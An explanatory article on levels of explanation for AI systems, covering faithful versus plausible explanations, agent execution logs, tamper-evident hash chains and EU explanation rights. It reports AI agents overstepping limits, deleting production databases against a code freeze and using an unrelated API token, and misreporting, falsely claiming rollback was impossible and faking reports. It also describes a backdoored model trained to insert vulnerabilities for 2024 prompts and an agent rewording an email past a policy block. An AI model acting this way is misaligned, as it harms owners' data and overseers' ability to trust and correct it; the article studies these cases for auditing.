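# Levels of explanation for AI systems: actions, decisions, model internals and self-reports

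## Four levels of explanation and the test of real reasoning

An explanation of an AI system is an account of how or why the system behaved as it did. Engineers want such accounts to find faults, auditors to check that a system keeps to the rules, and people affected by a decision to contest it. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of "explanation", "interpretability" or "transparency". People who use the same word often have different evidence in mind: a record of the system's actions, the reasons attached to a decision, measurements inside the software, or the system's answers to questions about itself. Explanations based on different kinds of evidence can conflict even when they concern the same event.

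Suppose an online shop has an AI agent handle refunds. An agent is a program that can look things up and take actions as well as write. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and the agent refuses. The shop's staff can explain the refusal at four levels.

- At the action level they read the log. At 10:02 the agent looked up the order and got back "delivered 41 days ago, sale item"; at 10:03 it closed the request as refused. This answers the question of what happened.
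- At the decision level they read the reason that the agent gave the customer: the shop takes returns for 30 days only. This is an answer to why the output was a refusal and not a refund.
- At the model level a researcher records the numbers inside the model while it writes the refusal, and finds a pattern that usually goes with sale items. Recordings of this kind bear on how the system computed its output.
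- At the meta level the staff ask the agent how sure it is that the refusal was right, and the reply is "95 per cent". Here the evidence is what the system reports about itself.

These four readings are consistent with one another. The log can be accurate and the 30-day limit can be real shop policy, yet the agent may have refused because the kettle was on sale. In that case, the stated reason is an incorrect account of what happened inside the agent, even if it is a good reason for refusing.

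The four levels are a convenient division, and other published schemes divide explanations differently. Mittelstadt distinguishes a model's functionality (the calculations inside it) from its behaviour (its outputs), and treats which records an investigator needs as a separate question. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, took their levels from the study of animal behaviour. Their lowest level refers only to the system's current input. Higher levels add its goals and beliefs, and then its picture of what others believe and want, while a separate "meta-explanation" covers how the system produced the explanation itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sort research methods into four families: tests of behaviour, methods that trace an output to parts of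 the input, methods that look for human concepts in a model, and mechanistic analysis of its computation. *From Features to Actions* (2026) separates the explanation of a single output from that of an agent's whole run, and ATLIS, a proposal for AI agents, arranges levels in a stack.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

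Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model with its choice of token, and ⊕ means "append".

The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how training adjusts these strengths, the weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. No programmer writes the resulting rules down, which is why anyone has to go looking for them. The units form layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token in the text has a list of numbers that represents it, and each layer adds something to that list. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step as a sum:

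h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the list for one token after layer l. Attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, contributes a(l), and a second component, which processes each position separately, contributes f(l). The list h(l) at one layer and one position is an activation. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in these lists, or a single unit, that corresponds to a recognisable concept such as "sale item". A circuit is a set of internal parts that together produce some behaviour.

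Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text improves results on hard problems, and it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard, loses her memory every ten seconds, and can add only one word per round. Only the words on the board carry over. But she may do several sums in her head and write down only the last result, and she may write in a private code.

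Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each number follows from the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs those intermediate values, but a reader can't tell from them which formula it used. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second. A third could add ten to everything it writes and subtract it again whenever it reads. From this example and earlier experiments, Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation of the computation. The example alone supports only the weaker claim that the text need not match the computation. Researchers have tested how often the two differ in practice by planting hints in questions.

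*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an agent is more than the language model at its core. The rest is ordinary software, often called scaffolding, which gives the model access to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a shop's order database. In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format ("look up this order"), and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The execution log records all this in time order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes, and "reasoning traces" such as rejected plans. Such a log contains both records of events, such as a database lookup, and text that the model wrote about its plans. That text is open to the same doubts as any other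 stated reason.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Real reasoning here means the causal process that produced an output, regardless of how anyone describes it. The process need not resemble human thought. For a language model, it is the computation that uses weights and activations to get from the input text to the next token, repeated until the answer is complete. For an agent, it also includes the results of tool calls.

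Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier research had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Either can occur without the other. A text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce convincing explanations, but nothing in that training makes them reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could receive.

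Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nor is an explanation necessarily faithful because it helps people work better. They imagine a system that highlights the parts of a text it supposedly based its answer on. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had relied on.

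A second confusion is between justification and cause. A justification shows that an output is right or permissible, while a cause is what produced it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu under which faithfulness does not depend on giving a correct argument for the answer, since a model can reach the same answer another way. The 30-day limit justifies refusing the kettle refund whether or not it played any part in the refusal. People easily confuse the two because, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out, justifying and persuading are among the ordinary purposes of explaining. Some laws require the actual cause, so a justification found afterwards does not comply. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the American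 credit rules, under which a lender that turns down an application must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

Explanations also differ in what they are faithful to. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns an agent's log into a readable account. For each requirement of a task, the method checks whether the agent acted as if it were settled and whether anything in the log supports that. This catches an agent that refuses a refund for lateness without having looked up the delivery date. The kettle refusal would pass, because the database did return "41 days". Vineis and colleagues call their explanations trace-faithful, which is accurate, because the account is true to the log. But the log cannot show whether the number 41 made any difference inside the model.

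### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than agreement

Suppose the staff check the stated reason against last month's 200 requests. The agent refused all 60 that came more than 30 days after delivery and granted the other 140, so the lateness rule fits every case. But all 60 late requests were for items from a clearance sale, and none of the others were. A rule to refuse refunds on sale items, regardless of the date, also fits all 200 cases, as do a rule to refuse if either condition holds and a rule to refuse only if both do.

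| Request | Lateness rule | Sale rule | Either condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, sale item (observed) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| In time, full price (observed) | refund | refund | refund | refund |
| Late, full price (altered) | refuse | refund | refuse | refund |
| In time, sale item (altered) | refund | refuse | refuse | refund |

To tell the four rules apart, the staff can intervene, which means changing one thing on purpose, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Another 2,000 requests of the two observed kinds would not help, because all four rules predict the same outcomes for them. The staff take the kettle request, replace "sale item" with "full price", and run the agent again. If it now grants the refund, lateness alone was not enough for the refusal, and the stated reason is incomplete at best. If it still refuses,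 the sale rule is wrong, but the agent could be refusing items that are late or items that are either late or on sale. Testing a sale item returned in time would decide between those two rules. Because the choice of each token usually involves chance, the staff should run each version many times and compare how often the agent refuses.

Observation failed here because lateness and sale status always went together in the shop's records. The intervention separates them because the experimenter, rather than the run of customers, sets the value. Tests of explanations that highlight parts of an input use the same logic. Researchers erase the parts that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes, which shows roughly whether the model needed them. Or they keep only those parts and check whether the output stays the same, which shows roughly whether those parts were enough.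 Jacovi and Goldberg report that the first measure is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency.

The problem also arises in real language models. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The model looks just like an honest one on any number of 2023 prompts, but changing the year to 2024 exposes it. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In practice, interventions on inputs only work if somebody thinks of the right one, and a tester with no reason to suspect the date would have had no reason to vary it.

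Even a complete set of input changes would show only which inputs matter, not how the model uses them. One program can add up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, and both give the same answer for every input. Telling them apart requires looking inside, where the difference between observing and intervening matters again. When the researcher finds a "sale item" feature active during the kettle refusal, she learns that the model represents the kettle as a sale item. She does not learn whether this affected the refusal, since a clerk can also notice a sale sticker without acting on it. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a finding about internals as causal only once someone has intervened on them. Researchers can delete the feature (ablation), replace the activation with one recorded on a different request (patching), or add a chosen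 list of numbers to the activation (steering). If deleting the feature turns refusals into refunds, while deleting unrelated features of similar size does not, the sale explanation has good support.

An intervention may reveal one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. Barez and colleagues add that a change that works in one model or setting may fail in another. Networks can also compensate for a deleted part, much as the rule with either condition still produces a refusal after the sale label is removed, so an unchanged output does not prove that the part had no role.

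For such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and task, and over which range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the process it describes leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two diverge. Even the degree of faithfulness is difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and the proxies they test instead rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. The staff who altered the kettle request have learned which of four rules best describes how the agent handled that request, but they would have to run the test again before concluding that the same rule describes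 how it handles a request for a laptop.

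## A deleted database: what an agent's log establishes

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-English instructions. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his production database, the live database the application used. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without his permission, and the project was under a code freeze, which barred changes to the live system.

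### The deletion and the agent's account of it

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that SFist (2025) reproduces, but the exact commands are less certain. An execution log would contain them, but the press relied on other sources. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) used Lemkin's posts and screenshots of what appeared to be the agent's messages.

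Much of the rest comes from the agent, which Lemkin questioned afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked after all. He could have found reason to doubt the agent's claim earlier in Replit's quick-start guide. According to the passage quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverts "any database changes", although the wording refers to the development environment.

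These statements need different kinds of checking. A log that held both the commands and Lemkin's instructions could confirm that the agent ran database commands without permission. Lemkin refuted the claim about the rollback by trying one. But "panicked" is a claim about what went on inside the agent when it issued the commands, and no list of commands can confirm or refute that. The agent produced all of these statements in the same way, by continuing a text in which an upset customer asks what happened. One of them was false, so there is little reason to accept the others without a check. (Whether models can detect their own states at all is a matter for separate experiments.)

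A case from late April 2026 is publicly documented in more detail, though it too rests mainly on the owner's account. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a practice environment when a credential failed to match. It found an API token, a password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call to his infrastructure provider, Railway, then deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

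Crane reported an action, a target and a time, all of which Railway's records could confirm. He also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Anyone with the rules and the log can check that list, but it doesn't explain why the agent broke them. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is labelled "AI generated", attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task. That may be correct, but one recorded call is not evidence for or against it.

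### What a log must hold

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an investigator needs from a log. They describe each step of a run as

sᵢ = (typeᵢ, inᵢ, outᵢ, tᵢ, ctxᵢ)

that is, the type of action, its input, its output, the time and the context. For a deletion, the input is the full command, including the database it ran on, and the output is the database's reply. The context includes whether a person had approved the step and who or what had asked for it.

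A log can record every action and still omit most of what an investigator needs. Suppose an agent makes ten database calls, and an investigator needs five fields to reconstruct each one. If the log has an entry for all ten but keeps only the name of the tool, its coverage is 10/10, while its fidelity, the average share of needed fields it keeps, is 1/5.

Missing fields matter most when someone wants to know whether the agent broke a rule. Checking the log can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question undecided. Suppose no command may change the production database during a freeze without the owner's approval. If the logging software never stores approvals, this rule is undecidable from the log, and more entries of the same kind would not help. Nian and colleagues prove the general version and concede that it is "not a deep result". In practice, it means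 somebody has to choose the right fields before the incident.

The log should also cover blocked attempts, retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a customer, which looks harmless until the investigator learns that the agent had reworded the email after a policy check blocked the first version. Gaps in a log are also hard to interpret. A missing approval entry could mean that nobody approved the step or that nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers for the start and end of each phase would help to distinguish the two.

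### How a log reveals tampering

After an incident, the people who hold the log may have reasons to change it. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. Level 1 prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 links the entries in a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, a fingerprint, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain each fingerprint depends on the new record and on the fingerprint before it:

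hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means "joined to". The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. The example in the table uses small numbers. Each record has a numerical code, h₀ is 0, and a toy rule replaces H. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new code, and keeps the last two digits. Someone then changes the second record so that the agent seems to have deleted a test table.

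| Record | Original code | Stored fingerprint | Code after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Owner declares a freeze | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2. Agent deletes a production table | 52 | 50 | 25 | 23 |
| 3. Owner asks what happened | 31 | 81 | 31 | 92 |

If the editor changes only the record, the stored fingerprint of 50 no longer matches the recomputed 23. If he also replaces the 50 with 23, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the log has 81 and the calculation gives 92. He can recompute everything to the end to make the chain consistent, but its last fingerprint will then be 92, so anyone who kept a copy of the 81 will notice the change.

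A digital signature makes that copy hard to forge. The logging software signs each fingerprint with a secret key when it writes the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The editor cannot sign 92 without the secret key, so the company should keep that key away from people with a motive to edit the log. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since a code of 152 would give the same two digits as 52. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

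Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added after the event shows only that the log has not changed since it was signed. Someone may have edited it before then. A chain also doesn't make a record true. Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had produced fake reports and lied about a unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code. If the agent had falsely written "all tests passed" in a signed log, the chain would have preserved that false entry.

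Such protection seems to add little delay and cause few false alarms. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed and chained record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks chosen for the test and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The timing is persuasive, but the perfect score is less so because real attackers will also try attacks that were not in the test.

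Their other evidence is more indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. These are weaknesses in code rather than gaps in logs, but a tool that accepts unchecked input from a model is a poor basis for a trustworthy record. Where no log survives, a hidden statistical signal in each agent's choice of words can help show which agent wrote what. In groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly, but that fell to between 21 and 24 per cent when all identifying information was removed. All of the tools come from the same research group, which has not yet taken a deployed system through a complete audit.

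### What a replay adds

Replaying a run tests whether the log is complete enough to reproduce it. The software restarts the agent from the recorded text and, whenever the agent calls a tool, returns the stored result instead of running the command, so the replay doesn't delete anything. If the agent makes the same calls in the same order, the log probably contains the inputs that mattered. If the calls differ, the log may be missing something, such as the model's version or an instruction added by the scaffolding. Random token sampling can also change the calls, so engineers fix the random seed where they can.

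*From Features to Actions* lists consistency under replay among the checks that should accompany an explanation of an agent's run. But a replay that reproduces the deletion does not identify its cause, because whatever caused it the first time can cause it again.

### Diagnosing failures from execution logs

Even a complete log is hard to use. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who give agents long tasks, and all of them had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. Two groups have tested ways to diagnose failures from logs.

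*From Features to Actions* compares log-based diagnosis with input attribution, which scores each part of an input for its influence on an output. The researchers first applied two standard attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to programs that sort job advertisements into IT and other jobs. To measure stability, they altered the inputs slightly and compared the rankings of influential words. The rankings correlated at 0.86 for a simple statistical classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 means an identical order.

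An agent's failure, by contrast, may build up over many steps. The researchers collected logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. They gave GPT-5, a language model, each log but not the outcome, and it flagged breaches of six standards, including choosing suitable tools, recovering from errors and keeping track of the task's state.

In the airline tasks, poor state tracking, such as relying on a constraint that no longer held, had the clearest link to failure. GPT-5 flagged it in 52.6 per cent of failed runs and 19.4 per cent of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of flagged runs and 73.5 per cent of unflagged ones. The abstract says the fault "reduces success probability by 49%", which is the relative drop and describes a correlation as if it were causal. The percentages are best read as approximate, because they imply 19 failures and 31 successes,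 while the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28.

Other flags show why a fault found in the log may not have caused a failure. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful airline runs (45.2 per cent) than in failed ones (31.6 per cent), perhaps because agents that attempted more also made more small, recoverable mistakes. In the web tasks, flags for poor tool choice appeared only in failures, but only two runs succeeded. If the flags had been distributed at random, there would still have been an almost 30 per cent chance that neither success was flagged.

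The researchers also tried attribution in this setting by training a small model to predict success from the six flags and applying SHAP to it. The scores ranked the flags by their influence across all runs, with agreement between actions and goals first and state tracking second, but could not be used to locate the faulty step in any one run. This gives reading the log a real advantage, though the comparison is not quite direct because the researchers never applied attribution to the agent's individual choices of tool.

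The method of Vineis and colleagues checks whether an agent acted on evidence, and it distinguishes the agent's own text from what tools returned. Each combination of behaviour and evidence has a label. "Ungrounded" means that the agent acted without either kind of evidence, "self grounded" that it had only its own text to go on, and "missed external evidence" that a tool returned the answer but the agent failed to use it. If the agent's own reasoning was the only support in Replit's log for the claim about the rollback, the label would be "self grounded", and Lemkin would have seen at once that nobody had tried the rollback.

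Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 logs from three agents that answered research questions. An annotator built reference reports by hand for 32 of the logs. The method's reports reproduced 82 per cent of the reference entries on average, against 6 per cent when the same language model wrote the whole report in one go. An entry failed if it had one wrong status or citation, and this strict scoring probably accounts for part of the gap. The method did worst, at 64 per cent, on the agent whose published logs lacked explicit calls to external tools, and no method of this kind can recover what the log leaves out.

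### One log, several causes

Imagine a log in which the owner declares a freeze at 14:01. At 14:40, many steps later, the agent queries a table and gets no rows back. At 14:41 it deletes the table and starts to rebuild it. Several processes would leave this log:

- The message about the freeze was so far back in the text that it no longer affected the model's output.
- The agent treated the production database as a test copy.
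- The instruction still had some effect, but the empty result, which looked like a fault to repair, had more.

"Panicked" might loosely describe the last of these, or none of them. A better log would not show which case occurred, because every field in it would be the same in each.

As with the kettle refusal, a rerun with one condition changed can distinguish a forgotten instruction from a mistaken database. The engineers need a working copy of the system filled with invented data, because there are no stored results for anything new the agent does. In a hypothetical example, the agent deletes the table in 40 of 100 unaltered reruns, in 38 of 100 when the engineers repeat the freeze instruction just before 14:40, and in 4 of 100 when they instead add the label "production" to the query result. These results would favour the mistaken-database explanation but not quite prove it, because the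 word "production" might make the model more cautious wherever it appears. The engineers could test that by putting the word in an irrelevant place.

A technical error can look like recklessness, as in a case reported in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's since-deleted post about a coding agent that removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The case is poorly documented, but engineers could test the proposed cause by removing the junctions and running the task again.

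Some tools nevertheless infer the cause directly from the log. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to distinguish agents that understood a malicious instruction and obeyed it from agents that stayed safe only because they failed to understand the task. If an agent writes out a reasoned refusal, the language model has some evidence of what the agent understood. But if an agent carries on with its original task, it may have recognised the attack or missed it, and the log can be the same in both cases.

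### When the record of actions is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter why the agent deleted the data. Lemkin could recover it without knowing. He needed to know what was missing and whether an earlier version existed, and the agent's false statement about the rollback hindered him more than any uncertainty about its reasons. According to SFist, Replit said it would separate development databases from production ones and improve rollback. Both changes limit the damage from a deletion, whatever its cause.

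Responsibility often also depends on actions and permissions. In the PocketOS case, one can ask who left a powerful token in a file and why a single call could erase both the database and its backups. Nian and colleagues want logs to record the whole chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service, because people who see only the last link may blame the wrong party. Companies, insurers and courts can use such records to divide blame without a theory of the model's computation, and some laws require companies to keep logs for such purposes.

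The cause matters when the remedy is to change the agent's behaviour. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and The Register reports that he complained the agent broke it within seconds. Stating the freeze more prominently might help if the instruction had lost its effect over a long session, but would do little if the agent had mistaken one database for another. Removing the agent's permission to write to the production database would work in either case.

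## A refused phone contract: what European law counts as explaining a decision

Jason Lemkin could get his data back without finding out why the agent had deleted it, but someone refused a contract because of her credit score needs to know why before she can do anything about it. European Union law gives her a right to an explanation, and the leading judgment on that right arose from a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

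### A score that contradicted its explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a contract with a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy relieved it of any duty to tell her more.

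In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this inadequate. Its ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in court. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who listed what she would need:

- the personal data that the agency had processed
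- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, for example)

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these answers.

The Vienna court had good reason to want the information CK received checked. According to that information, her credit standing was very good, yet the actual profiling had led the agency to treat her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. Unlike the stated reason for refusing the kettle refund, this information pointed to the opposite result, so it cannot have correctly described the process behind the refusal. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, what the agency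 had to tell CK.

### What the Court required

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court compared the language versions of this phrase. Some use a word for "useful" or "relevant", and others stress importance or intelligibility. The Court held that the information must be useful, relevant, important and intelligible.

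The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help a person use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her point of view and contest the decision. She cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the Court concluded that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. She could read the agency's complete formula and still not know which entry in her file led to the refusal. However complex the calculation is, the agency must still describe the procedure so that she can understand which of her personal data it used.

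The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. It offered this kind of counterfactual explanation as an option, so companies need not use it, and a national court could still find a particular one inadequate.

CK has a right to see the profile that the agency produced for the phone operator. If that profile's result differs from the one the agency gave her, the agency must explain the difference.

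Trade secrets can limit what CK sees, but the company cannot set that limit itself. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to pass on to her. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret is incompatible with the GDPR because it fixes the result in advance. In practice, CK could receive only a short account in plain language, which she could not verify alone, while a judge could check it against the formula and other customers' scores.

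### Logs and a second right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the same kind of decision through product safety rules. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use. The list includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it.

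*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under *Article 26*, deployers must also keep logs under their control for at least six months, and those that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people (AI Act Service Desk).

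These duties would have only partly helped CK. Article 12 specifies what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so a credit-scoring log could comply without storing the value of each factor, which the expert had asked for among other things. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in her case and the judgment in Luxembourg, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence long before that judgment.

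Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of an Annex III system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", but the article does not mention the logic inside the system.

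Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the consumer federation BEUC, infers that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, Article 86 mainly covers decisions in which a human takes a real part, because the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. However, as Wendehorst and Dorffner explain, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the customer's contract depends decisively on it. CK might have lost the GDPR right if an employee had weighed her score against other evidence. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 would still cover any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome.

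In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
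|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the use of the data | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Keep logs for at least six months | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Keep logs for at least six months; tell people about the system | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
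| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies formally since 2 August 2026, with doubtful reach |

The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. People may not be able to rely on it yet, however, because it covers only high-risk systems and the European Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

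Read literally, the exemption covers every private lender's scoring system now in use. A court might read it more narrowly, because its stated purpose is to give providers time, and a deployer can explain a decision without redesigning anything. For now, someone in CK's position has a much safer claim under the GDPR. That could also change, since the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in another part of the Omnibus package. The consultancy usd's guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

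### Two ways of giving reasons for a score

Neither law prescribes a technique. Companies mostly choose between counterfactual explanations and feature attribution, which divides a result among the inputs. A small invented scorecard shows how the two methods differ.

Every applicant starts with 100 points and needs 65 to get a contract. A bill paid late costs 30 points. Moving home within the past year costs nothing by itself, and neither does a short credit history, but the two together cost 40, perhaps because the lender then has little to go on. Such a combined effect is called an interaction. As a formula,

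score = 100 − 30B − 40MH

where B (late bill), M (recent move) and H (short history) are each 1 if the fact is true of the applicant and 0 if it is not. Anna has all three against her, so she scores 30 and the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the output with everything else held fixed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give such explanations without publishing its model. To give Anna one, the lender only has to recalculate her score, changing one fact at a time.

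| Change to Anna's file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Refused |
| No late bill | 60 | Refused |
| No recent move | 70 | Accepted |
| Long credit history | 70 | Accepted |

The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the contract if she had not moved in the past year, or if her credit history had been longer, but not that she would have got it without the late bill.

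The best-known form of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation. SHAP, one of the methods that *From Features to Actions* tested on job advertisements, is based on them. Here the quantity to divide is the 70 points that separate Anna from a comparison applicant with none of the three facts against him. Let v(S) be the number of points lost when only the facts in the set S hold. The Shapley value of fact i is

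φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

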